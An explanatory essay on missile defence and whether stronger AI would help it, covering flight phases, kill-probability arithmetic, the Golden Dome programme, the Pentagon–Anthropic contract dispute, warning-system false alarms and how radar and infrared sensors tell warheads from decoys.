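# Stronger AI for missile defence: the arguments for and against accelerating it

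## How missile defence works and where AI enters it

Missile defence means detecting, tracking and destroying enemy missiles in flight. The United States has pursued it since 1957. According to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), it has spent more than $400 billion in 2020 dollars, most of that on stopping long-range nuclear missiles. Israel, Russia, China, India and several other states also have systems. The weapon that destroys the missile is called an interceptor. It is usually a smaller missile, but the term also covers lasers and other devices.

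Governments and some AI researchers now argue that faster progress in AI would make countries safer, because better software would let them stop more missiles. Modern missile defences use software throughout, but its tasks change over the course of a missile's flight, and the time available for them ranges from half an hour to a few seconds.

### The flight of a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 km. It burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts the rest of the way, like a thrown stone. A missile would cover the roughly 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston in about 40 minutes. Engineers divide the flight into three phases.

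The boost phase lasts three to five minutes, from ignition until the last engine stops. The missile is easiest to find in this phase because it is one large object with a bright exhaust plume, but it is hard to reach in time. The American Physical Society estimates that an interceptor rocket based on land, at sea or in the air has to start within about 500 km of the intercept point, fly at 5 km/s or more, and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. It therefore has to be stationed near the country that owns the missile. The alternative is to keep interceptors in orbit.

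The midcourse phase comes next. On a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, it consists of 20 to 30 minutes of coasting through space. The defender now has more time, but no longer has a single obvious target. The missile has released its warhead, which is about a metre long, along with a spent rocket stage, scraps of insulation and any decoys the attacker packed. A foil balloon and a nuclear warhead travel along the same path because there is no air to slow the lighter object. Engineers call this collection of objects the threat cloud.

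The terminal phase begins at an altitude of about 100 km, where the warhead meets the atmosphere, and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the final ten seconds or so. A terminal interceptor must therefore be based close to what it protects, so it can cover a city or a military base but hardly a whole country.

Most of the missiles that defences shoot down in today's wars are slower and shorter-ranged than ICBMs. Israel designed Iron Dome to intercept artillery shells and simple rockets that fly 7 to 70 km at about 1 km/s and carry the explosive power of about 10 kg of TNT. Such rockets are in the air for a couple of minutes at most and never leave the atmosphere, so light decoys would not help them. The medium-range ballistic missiles that Iran has fired at Israel travel about 1,000 km at about 3 km/s, compared with more than 7 km/s for an ICBM warhead.

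Cruise missiles are closer to small pilotless jets. They fly under engine power the whole way, slowly by missile standards, and so low that the curve of the earth hides them from distant ground radars. A hypersonic glider launches on a rocket, like a ballistic warhead, then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, turning as it goes. A defender can calculate where a coasting warhead will land from its position and velocity, but has to keep updating the estimate for a glider.

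### Seven steps and three kinds of software

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system that now defends the continental United States against ICBMs. It has 40 interceptors in silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, and four at Vandenberg, California. GMD follows a sequence that any missile defence must follow in some form: detect the launch, track what comes out of it, discriminate (tell real warheads from decoys and debris), assign interceptors to targets, decide to fire, intercept, and check the result. Battle management refers to the software and people that combine the sensor data and decide which interceptor to fire at which target.

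Software can do these jobs using fixed rules, narrow systems or general models. Fixed rules are instructions that engineers write in advance, such as equations of motion, thresholds and tables of priorities. A narrow system is software that engineers build or train for one task, such as classifying radar tracks, usually by showing it many examples. A general model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a large AI model that can do many kinds of task. The Pentagon does not publish its code, so sorting today's software into these classes takes some inference.

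Detection is the most settled step. Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plume and forward-based radars detect the missile, giving warning within a minute of launch. Fixed rules can handle most of the detection, since few things burn so hot and climb so fast. Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland then track the missile. Tracking also relies mostly on physics, because without drag a few good measurements of position and speed are enough to calculate the rest of the path. The radars must keep taking measurements, though, or small errors grow.

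Discrimination is harder, and proposals for AI tend to focus on it. GMD has two radars for this, one on a floating platform whose home port is in Hawaii and one at Clear, Alaska. They send what data they can to the kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that separates from its booster and hits the target. The kill vehicle's computer follows fixed rules to compare its infrared sensor's readings with information engineers loaded beforehand about how the warhead should look, so the result is only as reliable as that information.

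In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI tools that merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and intelligence reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The office said existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". The new tools must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Sorting radar returns suits a narrow system, but reading intelligence reports alongside them is closer to what a general model does, so the finished product may well contain both. A warhead travelling at 7 km/s covers 35 km in five seconds, so a tool with that delay could inform a commander but could not steer an interceptor in its last moments.

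Today, air-defence units mostly assign their own interceptors. A unit typically comes as a package with its own sensor, interceptors and command post, and its software follows set rules about which target to engage first. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the US Army's space and missile defence forces, wants to break up those packages. Under Golden Dome, the planned American shield, any sensor could supply data to the best-placed interceptor, he told reporters in October 2026, according to Military Times. Connecting the units this way multiplies the possible pairings of weapon and target.

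A consortium of nine companies is guiding development of the software that would connect Golden Dome's parts. Contributors include Anduril, Palantir, Scale AI, Aalyria and Swoop (Thomas, *Anduril, Palantir Join Golden Dome Software Effort*, 2026). The programme's first large tests focused on this software (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Separately, Northrop Grumman has partnered with the AI firm Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI. The companies use the general term "AI", but matching interceptors to targets is a narrow task, even if their products can do more.

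People decide whether to launch a GMD interceptor, based on what the software shows them. Some officers find this too slow. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, has called for replacing isolated systems that wait for decisions at human speed with an automated network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports similar views among other senior commanders. Supervised autonomy falls between human decision and full automation. The machine selects and fires while a person watches and can stop it. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its new software to support the whole range, from alerts that an analyst reviews to automated workflows.

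The value of extra speed depends on the phase of flight. In the boost phase, or when a rocket is seconds from a town, a slow decision means a missed interception. In midcourse, the crew has minutes to spare but does not know which object to hit. Some of the proposed automation is for routine work rather than split-second decisions. *5 Ways Industry Is Collaborating to Develop Golden Dome* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) describes Army interest in AI that would take over checks such as whether a system's timing data agree with satellite time. A general model would fit best in the staff work around the decision, such as summarising a confused situation for a commander.

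Interception happens too fast for anyone on the ground to help much. The booster sends a kill vehicle 1.4 metres long toward the predicted meeting point at about 7.2 km/s. About a minute before impact, the objects in the threat cloud appear on its infrared sensor as points of light, and the sensor can resolve them further only in the last few seconds. Small thrusters push the vehicle into the path of the object its computer has picked, and the collision destroys that object. Current kill vehicles have a limited data link to the ground, although the next design will probably improve it. More capable software would therefore have to run on board for the final seconds, which favours a small narrow system over a large general model.

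Last, the defender has to find out whether the shot worked. GMD uses radar and 22 small infrared payloads, carried on commercial satellites, that detect the flash of the collision. The flash might show whether the interceptor hit something heavy or only a balloon, but it is less clear that the flash could distinguish a warhead from a piece of the booster. Each payload has only three single-pixel detectors, so software has little data to analyse, whether it uses fixed rules or a trained system. A reliable answer would let crews fire again only at what survived, a tactic called "shoot-look-shoot" that GMD has never tested.

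### Kill probability and what it leaves out

Kill probability, written *p*, is the chance that one interceptor destroys the object the defender fires it at. Military Embedded Systems' *Golden Dome* (2025) gives a standard list of what must go right: the supporting systems work, communications hold, the interceptor is reliable, it selects the correct target, the target falls within its sensor's field of view, and the kill vehicle can swerve far enough to reach it. These chances multiply, so if each of the six were 95%, *p* would be about 74%. AI might raise the figure for target selection, but it can't fix a rocket motor that fails in flight. As a rough guide to real values, GMD interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, under scripted conditions that the Pentagon has consistently rated low in realism.

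Defenders make up for a modest *p* by firing a salvo. One interceptor misses with probability 1 - *p*, and *n* interceptors all miss with probability (1 - *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one of them hits is

1 - (1 - *p*)^*n*

If *p* = 0.7, each shot has a 30% chance of missing. Two shots both miss 9% of the time, so they destroy the target 91% of the time. Four shots raise this to 99%. GMD's operators would fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead.

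The formula assumes that interceptors fail independently, so a miss by the first does not make a miss by the second more likely. The American Physical Society points out that extra interceptors don't help when the failure comes from a design flaw they all share or from an inability to pick out the warhead. Suppose the defence mistakes a decoy for the warhead half the time and fires both interceptors at the object it chooses. The chance of stopping the warhead is then half of 91%, or about 46%. Firing more interceptors at the same object cannot raise that chance above 50%, but distinguishing warheads from decoys more reliably could. This is the best arithmetical reason to want AI in the midcourse phase, provided that the sensors record some difference between the two that AI can detect.

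Whether a result is good also depends on the payload of the leakers, the warheads that get past the defence. Iron Dome reportedly disables 80 to 90% of the rockets it engages, or 40 to 45% of all the rockets launched against the area it defends. When the warheads weigh 10 kg, that spares a town a great deal of damage. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Roughly half failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American defences intercepted 60 to 80% of the rest. About ten warheads struck their targets, which included two air bases, and did little damage.

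A defence with a 91% chance of stopping each incoming missile, as in the salvo example, would be highly successful against conventional rockets. Against ten nuclear warheads, the same defence would have only about a 39% chance (0.91^10) of stopping them all, and a single warhead over a major city could kill a million people.

A continent's size makes it even harder to defend. An Iron Dome interceptor reaches at most about 70 km, which is enough to protect a city and its surroundings. Covering a continent with short-range interceptors would be unaffordable, so a continental defence has to intercept most missiles earlier, either near the enemy's launch sites or in space, where decoys work.

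### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the US plan for a shield over the whole country. President Donald Trump ordered it on 27 January 2025, and it was originally called Iron Dome for America. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, which argues for the plan, quotes the order's two aims: to deter and defend against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", and to "guarantee its secure second-strike capability".

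Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) describes the threat of such retaliation as one of the main ways the United States deters a nuclear attack. Rivals rely on the same threat, so one side's missile defences can look to the other like a way to block its retaliation. Russia and China have already made that complaint.

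The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* describes a long bipartisan consensus that American missile defences should cope with a small number of missiles from a state such as North Korea, while the country relied on deterrence against Russia and China. Trump's order extends missile defence to those "peer" adversaries. In May 2025 Trump promised protection "close to 100%" and delivery within three years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*.

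The plan that General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, set out on 17 September 2026 is much more modest, at least at first. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that it has two stages. The first, due by 2028, mainly connects weapons and sensors that the Pentagon already has, to defend against a rogue state or against "decapitation", which El Cronista explains as a surprise attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off before they can order a response. Since most of this hardware exists, much of what is new in the first stage will be software. The second stage, due in 2035, would add directed-energy weapons such as lasers, new sensors and communications, and quantum technology.

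Space-based interceptors have their own development schedule. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, flight tests begin in 2027, and the Space Force hopes to demonstrate a first capability in orbit in 2028.

Funding is the least certain part of Golden Dome. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate majority pass spending without votes from the other party. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested another $17.5 billion, 98% of which depended on a second reconciliation law, according to the Congressional Research Service. Guetlein warned in August that without new money "there is no Golden Dome because there is no funding", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, ‘There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding’* (2026). In September the Senate majority leader,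 John Thune, indicated that reconciliation was unlikely to provide the money.

By November the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that carries existing budget lines forward, and Golden Dome had almost no regular budget line to carry. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, nevertheless said she was not worried. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes Holmes as saying that the programme had obligated all of its funding, meaning it had already committed the money to contracts. Holmes and Guetlein can both be right, because signed contracts keep present work going but a fully committed budget leaves nothing for the next round.

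In the same week, Senate appropriators proposed a bill that would give Golden Dome $9.4 billion in ordinary annual funds on top of the roughly $400 million in the base request. The total is a little over half of what the Pentagon wanted. They also asked for an independent cost estimate, since Guetlein puts the cost of the whole project at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion for a system that does everything in Trump's order.

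## The case for giving missile defence stronger AI

One of the clearest public arguments for AI in missile defence came out of contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in autumn 2025. They were discussing a new deployment of Claude on a military AI platform. Anthropic wanted to keep two bans in the contract, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and AI work, wanted the contract to allow every lawful use. To show why, he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a missile attack.

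### The question and the disputed answer

Albergotti made the story public in February 2026 in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. In this version, Michael asked Amodei in early December whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for American soil and its models could stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

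A defence official gave the Washington Post a different version, which appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. In that version, the meeting was in January, the scenario involved a single intercontinental missile, and the answer was roughly that the Pentagon could call and the two sides would work something out. In Michael's own account, from an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), the scenario involved a barrage of missiles and the reply was "just call me every time something happens".

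The discrepancies over the date and the missile are easier to resolve. Michael later swore in a court declaration that the meeting took place on 4 December 2025, which fits Albergotti's report. An ICBM warhead flies at far more than five times the speed of sound, so "hypersonic" and "intercontinental" could describe the same weapon.

Accounts of Anthropic's answer conflict. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's account "patently false" and told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have let its models support missile defence. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm the opposite. But he also said in the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic agreed to an exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. Both sides therefore describe Anthropic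 as willing to let Claude help against missiles, but they disagree about whether it would have given permission in advance or required someone to ask each time.

Michael's wording on the podcast suggests one way to reconcile them. He quotes Amodei as replying "just call me if you need another exception", which could refer to cases nobody had thought of yet. The Pirate Wires version is harder to read that way.

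Michael's declaration says the Pentagon would have had to call "in real time" for an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy. That policy was purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Michael told All-In that the company could change the model whenever it liked, but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence to the contrary. If the Pentagon had acted without reaching Anthropic, it might have breached the contract, but Anthropic could not have blocked it from using the model. A model can still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, so Michael's worry about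 a refusal in the middle of an operation is more plausible than the worry about remote interference.

After Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses of its products, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026, which shut those products out of defence work. Anthropic sued. A California court set aside one designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the other 2-1 in September, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

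Michael's larger complaint was having to ask for exceptions at all. When he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found contract terms that, by his account, barred the military from using Claude to plan a strike or move a satellite. A shield with weapons in orbit could easily involve both. Michael argued that nobody could list every use the military might find over the next 20 years. In November 2026 he was still telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, since missile defence requires battle management.

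A defender does need to settle permissions before an attack, but missile defence is a weak example for the wider demand because Anthropic had already agreed to that use. Michael wrote to Amodei that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive," in an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Someone who does accept the distinction can favour AI for shooting down missiles and still oppose it for other autonomous weapons.

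### Ninety seconds

Michael gave a fuller version of the scenario on All-In in March 2026. China launches a hypersonic missile, and the defence has 90 seconds before the missile separates and hides its payload among decoys. The plan is to hit it from space. A person cannot react in time and may not be able to pick out the target by eye, so a machine has to do it. Michael told Pirate Wires that stationing people in orbit to aim and fire the weapons would be impractical. AI could tell a decoy from a warhead or a spent missile body, and choose the weapon that best suits the trajectory.

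The 90 seconds are believable for hitting a missile in its boost phase, but not in midcourse, where the difficulty is telling warheads from decoys. Michael's scenario conflates these two problems. An interceptor has to sort decoys only if it arrives after separation, when it usually has more time. AI might help with either problem, though the tasks differ. A boost-phase intercept also depends on orbital interceptors that the Space Force has not yet demonstrated.

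Michael ranks uses of autonomous weapons by what happens when the machine makes a mistake. A laser failing to hit a drone is a minor mistake, but the military should accept much less risk over a crowded city. Michael said the Pentagon does not consider any system that seriously endangers civilians ready for use. An interception in space is "pretty low risk" because nobody is nearby and the target is already on its way to attack. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports another example, a laser that shoots down drones without waking the soldiers asleep on a base.

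This is a sensible way to think about stray shots, but it is less useful for accurate shots at the wrong target. If software mistook a foreign satellite launch for an attack and destroyed the rocket, the emptiness of space would not make the mistake less serious.

Amodei agrees with part of this case, despite the dispute with the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His objection was that today's leading models are not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

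### Three different proposals

People who want "faster AI" for missile defence can mean quite different things by it.

The most modest proposal is to put today's AI into existing defences. Examples include the Defense Innovation Unit's request for tools that merge sensor data and Michael's suggestion that drones and lasers use software trained to recognise targets. This requires faster buying, testing and installation, but not a better general model than those already on sale, and narrow systems suit many of the jobs. Engineers can also check the results directly by running the new software on recorded radar tracks and comparing it with the old.

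A second group wants to build military AI faster than rivals do. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to put AI into everything the military does, more quickly and effectively than adversaries such as China, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Michael adds that China is stealing American models and will remove their safeguards, so American forces could face a less restricted version of their own technology. On this view, if American software gets better at identifying decoys but Chinese software gets equally better at designing them, the United States has spent money without gaining an advantage.

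The most ambitious proposal is to gain a general lead in AI and use it to develop a missile shield. Under this proposal, sufficiently capable models would do the research themselves, finding better sensors and perhaps ways to make interceptors cheap. Michael and Amodei each support part of this argument. Michael compares advanced AI to "50,000 geniuses in a data center" and thinks it could let even a small country coerce the world. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead, supports controls on chip exports, and says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither man claims in these remarks that a lead in AI would produce a missile shield. The leading country would still have to design, build and deploy the hardware before rivals caught up.

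Evidence for one of these proposals does little to support the others. If a new classifier halved the errors in sorting radar tracks, that would be an excellent reason to buy it. But it would give the Pentagon almost no reason to lift restrictions on general models, and give a country even less reason to race to train bigger ones. Michael moved between all three proposals in one podcast, which is natural in conversation but makes the case sound more unified than it is.

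### The Atlantic Council's case for a shield

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument for missile defence itself. It estimates that missile defences saved hundreds and perhaps thousands of lives in Israel, in the Gulf states and aboard American ships during the recent war in the Middle East. GMD, which defends the American homeland, relies on technology from the 1990s and early 2000s. The Defense Intelligence Agency expects North Korea to have 50 ICBMs by 2035. The Atlantic Council puts China's force at 460 ICBMs, and Russia's at 330 ICBMs and 192 submarine-launched missiles. Russia also has Avangard, a hypersonic glider, and is developing a larger ICBM, Sarmat.

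The Atlantic Council argues that missile defence can help deter attacks without being perfect. North Korea or Iran might not respond to threats of retaliation in the usual way, so it says the United States should be able to defeat whatever they launch. Against Russia and China, the aim is to make them doubt that any strike would work. The Council quotes Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, who argues that an attacker should expect to gain too little and lose too much. It is especially concerned about a Russian strategy that some American officials call "escalate to de-escalate", which uses coercive threats, including limited nuclear use, to end a conventional war on Russia's terms.

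A worked example shows why an imperfect defence could matter here. Suppose an attacker wants to hit five military bases and wants to be 90% sure of hitting all of them. With no defence and perfectly reliable missiles, five warheads are enough. Now suppose the defence stops each warhead with a probability of 0.6. If the attacker aims *n* warheads at each base, the chance of hitting all five is

(1 - 0.6^*n*)^5

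The smallest *n* that brings this to 90% is 8, so the attacker needs 40 warheads. If better discrimination raised the defence's chance of stopping each warhead to 0.8, the attacker would need 18 per base, or 90 in all. North Korea's projected 50 missiles, with one warhead each, would be enough for the 40-warhead attack but far short of the 90. Russia could launch either attack, but a strike with 40 or 90 warheads would no longer look limited, and Russia would have to expect a correspondingly large reply.

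The best argument for improving the software is probably that a modest increase in the chance of each interception succeeding greatly increases the number of missiles an attacker must fire. This assumes that interceptions fail independently and that the defence has enough interceptors to engage every warhead.

The Atlantic Council wants such a shield to include weapons in orbit, modern interceptors on land and at sea, and cyber or electronic attacks that could stop a launch before it happens. It also wants defences against drones, which Trump's order does not mention. Today's satellites can warn of a launch and predict where a missile will land, but they cannot track it precisely enough to guide an interceptor. New satellites would follow each missile from launch to destruction and check whether the interception worked.

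The Atlantic Council thinks Golden Dome is much more feasible now than a similar shield was in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration proposed one under the Strategic Defense Initiative. It credits AI as one of six advances, along with cheaper space launches and progress in manufacturing, sensors, communications and computing. Someone could therefore accept the whole case for Golden Dome and still think AI contributes little to its feasibility.

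### Six premises

Put together, the argument that stronger AI would make a country safer from missiles rests on six premises.

1. People are too slow. This holds best in the boost phase, as in Michael's 90 seconds, and worst in midcourse.

2. Stronger AI does the steps better. It has to beat the fixed rules and narrow systems already in use, on the data that real sensors collect, against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Beating an unaided person would be a much easier test and the wrong one.

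3. Those steps are what limits the shield. In the earlier example, with six conditions at 95% each, perfect target selection would raise the kill probability only from 74% to 77%. But if target selection worked just half the time and the other five stayed at 95%, making it perfect would double the kill probability, from 39% to 77%. The value of AI therefore depends on where a particular defence is weakest, and better software does not by itself put more interceptors in the silos.

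4. The defender gains more than the attacker. Attackers can use AI too, to design decoys or to coordinate a salvo. Michael's warning about stolen models is awkward for his own side here, since a defender cannot count on keeping an advantage that its rival can copy.

5. Rivals cannot cancel the gain. They might build more missiles, or missiles of a kind the shield handles badly. In the example of the five bases, North Korea could undo the improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 by adding 40 single-warhead missiles to its projected 50. Whether it could afford them is another matter.

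6. The added risks are smaller than the benefit. The risks include shots at the wrong target, crews who trust the machine too readily, and a rival who starts to fear for its own ability to retaliate. For general models there is also the question of reliability: Anthropic's court complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, states that the company never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

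The three proposals depend on these premises to different degrees. Putting today's AI into a battery that protects a town from rockets depends mostly on the second, third and sixth. It could be worth doing even if the enemy adapts in a few years, because it would save lives until then. Racing a rival makes little sense unless the fourth and fifth hold. Getting a shield from a general lead in AI also depends on the fourth and fifth, and the lead must last long enough for factories to turn designs into hardware. The Atlantic Council's version depends less on the second and third, because a shield that only has to create doubt can let some warheads through. It depends more on the fifth, because a government that doubts its missiles will get through has a strong reason to build more.

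## Detecting launches and telling warheads from decoys

Sensing is a good test of whether stronger AI would outperform the software already in use. Detection and tracking already work well, mostly using fixed rules. Identifying which track belongs to the warhead is much harder, and almost all the published evidence that AI can do it comes from simulations.

### From plume to track

The United States has watched for launches from orbit since 1970, when it put up the first Defense Support Program satellite. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, as Albon reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). The satellites detected Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and they also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

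Their main successor is the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. It images the whole surface of the earth every ten seconds, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from a Washington think tank. From the plume it can estimate the missile's type, its speed when the engines stop, its trajectory and its likely point of impact. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April 2026 that the satellites were detecting Iranian launches and warning American forces in real time (Combs 2026, *No one can hear you screen*). Whiting has an interest in praising the system, but SBIRS also detected more than a dozen Iranian missiles fired at American personnel in Iraq in January 2020.

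AI might save a few seconds in detecting and tracking a launch. The American Physical Society estimates that sensors first detect a liquid-fuelled ICBM about 45 seconds after launch and need about 20 more to collect enough data to aim an interceptor. For a solid-fuelled missile the figures are about 30 and 15 seconds. The society thinks that machine learning and better sensors might shorten the wait, though nobody has worked out by how much. Unless sensors detect the missile earlier, software could save at most those 15 to 20 seconds. That would still help in the boost phase, because the society estimates that a 30-second delay shortens a fast interceptor's reach against a liquid-fuelled missile by about 120 km. At that rate, saving 20 seconds would add about 80 km.

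A single satellite measures the direction of a plume but not its distance, so radars take over the tracking. The largest American warning radars have a range of more than 3,000 miles (4,800 km), and a transportable radar that examines missiles more closely has a range of almost 2,000 miles, according to Millennium Post's *Eyes in the sky, radars on the ground*. During the boost phase, a radar can estimate the missile's length, which helps to classify it. But the radar gets only 10 to 20 measurements in that time, which makes the missile hard to detect and classify, according to *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle*.

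After burnout the track has to stay accurate for many minutes. If a radar misjudges a warhead's speed by 1 m/s and then loses contact, the predicted position will be off by about 1 km after 17 minutes. Combining sensors helps. Take a radar that locates an object to within 100 m and a second sensor, with independent errors, that locates it to within 300 m. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its squared error gives a combined error of

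1/√(1/100² + 1/300²) ≈ 95 m

When the errors follow the usual bell curve, no software can improve on that weighting. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge*, by two defence-industry analysts, also concludes that other technologies probably suit trajectory calculations better than AI does. A trained system has more to contribute when 20 objects fly close together and the computer has to match one sensor's detections to another's. If it swaps two tracks, the interceptor will fly towards the wrong object even if the classifier identified the right one.

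All of this depends on the radars surviving. Iran hit key American radars during the 2026 war, as Novelly reported in *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve,’* (2026). Better software can extract more information from the remaining sensors, but it can't recover the measurements that lost radars would have taken.

### False alarms

A warning system has to judge thousands of harmless events for every real attack, so even a tiny error rate can make most of its alarms false. Imagine that satellites detect ten sources of heat a day that might be a missile, and that the system mistakes one harmless event in 100,000 for an attack. That comes to 3,650 events and 0.0365 false alarms a year, or one false alarm about every 27 years. If a real attack is expected once in 50 years (0.02 a year) and always sets off the alarm, the share of alarms that are false is

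0.0365 / (0.0365 + 0.02) ≈ 65%

A system that was right about 99.999% of harmless events would therefore still be wrong about most of the attacks it reported.

Ten events a day may be an underestimate. CSIS reports that the US Air Force detected and tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014, or about 22 a day. At that rate, the same system would raise a false alarm every 12 or 13 years, and 80% of its alarms would be false. But many of those events must have been easy to dismiss, because infrared sources such as wildfires don't climb into space as missiles do.

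The error rate in the example is invented, so the calculation is most useful for comparing remedies. With ten events a day, a classifier that made a tenth as many mistakes would cut the share of alarms that are false from 65% to about 15%. Adding a radar instead, one that wrongly confirmed only one in 100 of the satellites' false alarms, would cut it to below 2%. AI has a fair chance of producing the better classifier, because engineers have thousands of real heat events a year to train it on, and American intelligence keeps a catalogue of the infrared signatures of missiles and aircraft. The radar check works only if the radar and the satellites fail for different reasons and report by different routes.

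Three Cold War false alarms show why the route from sensor to screen matters. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, and the displays showed first a couple of missiles and then hundreds. The fault recurred three days later. Each time, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and found no sign of an attack.

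On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered their sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm.

Only the 1983 incident involved the kind of mistake shown in the worked example, and a better classifier might well have prevented it. No plume classifier would have helped in 1979 or 1980, because the sensors were working and the fault was in a later part of the warning system.

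In all three cases people also had some minutes to think. A boost-phase defence that has to fire about a minute after launch would not give them that time. The American Physical Society also notes that interceptors fired at a supposed North Korean missile could come down in China or Russia. The stakes are higher still for a country that plans to launch on warning, firing its own nuclear missiles before the reported ones land.

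### Why light decoys work, and what might give them away

A light decoy can keep pace with a warhead only where there is no air. An object of mass *m* and frontal area *A*, moving at speed *v* through air of density *ρ*, slows at a rate of

*C* *ρ* *v*² *A* / 2*m*

where *C* depends on its shape. If a balloon has the same size and shape as a warhead but a three-hundredth of the mass, it slows 300 times as fast once both reach the atmosphere. In space *ρ* is practically zero, and the difference disappears. In midcourse, then, the defender has to look for other differences, chiefly in motion, temperature and radar return.

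Engineers usually spin a warhead to keep it stable. A spinning cone wobbles slowly around its direction of travel, like a top, in a motion called precession. Decoys and debris have no motor to spin them and tumble instead, according to *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images*. Radar can detect the difference because a surface moving towards it at speed *v* raises the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/*λ*, where *λ* is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a nose cone wobbling towards the radar at 0.3 m/s raises the frequency by 20 cycles per second.

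However, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022) assume in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* that decoys also precess, but with a wider wobble, and that only the debris tumbles. The two papers can disagree because the attacker decides how its decoys move. An attacker who spins them properly removes much of the signal that distinguishes them from warheads.

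Temperature differs because a thin balloon stores little heat. The temperature *T* of a surface changes according to

heat capacity × d*T*/d*t* = heat absorbed - heat radiated

A balloon with the same coating as a warhead but a hundredth of its heat capacity warms in sunlight and cools in shadow about a hundred times as fast. From 100 km away, even a fairly large object fills only a single pixel of the sensor's image, as *Estimating Shape and Micro-Motion Parameter of Rotationally Symmetric Space Objects* explains, so software has to work from how that point of light brightens and fades.

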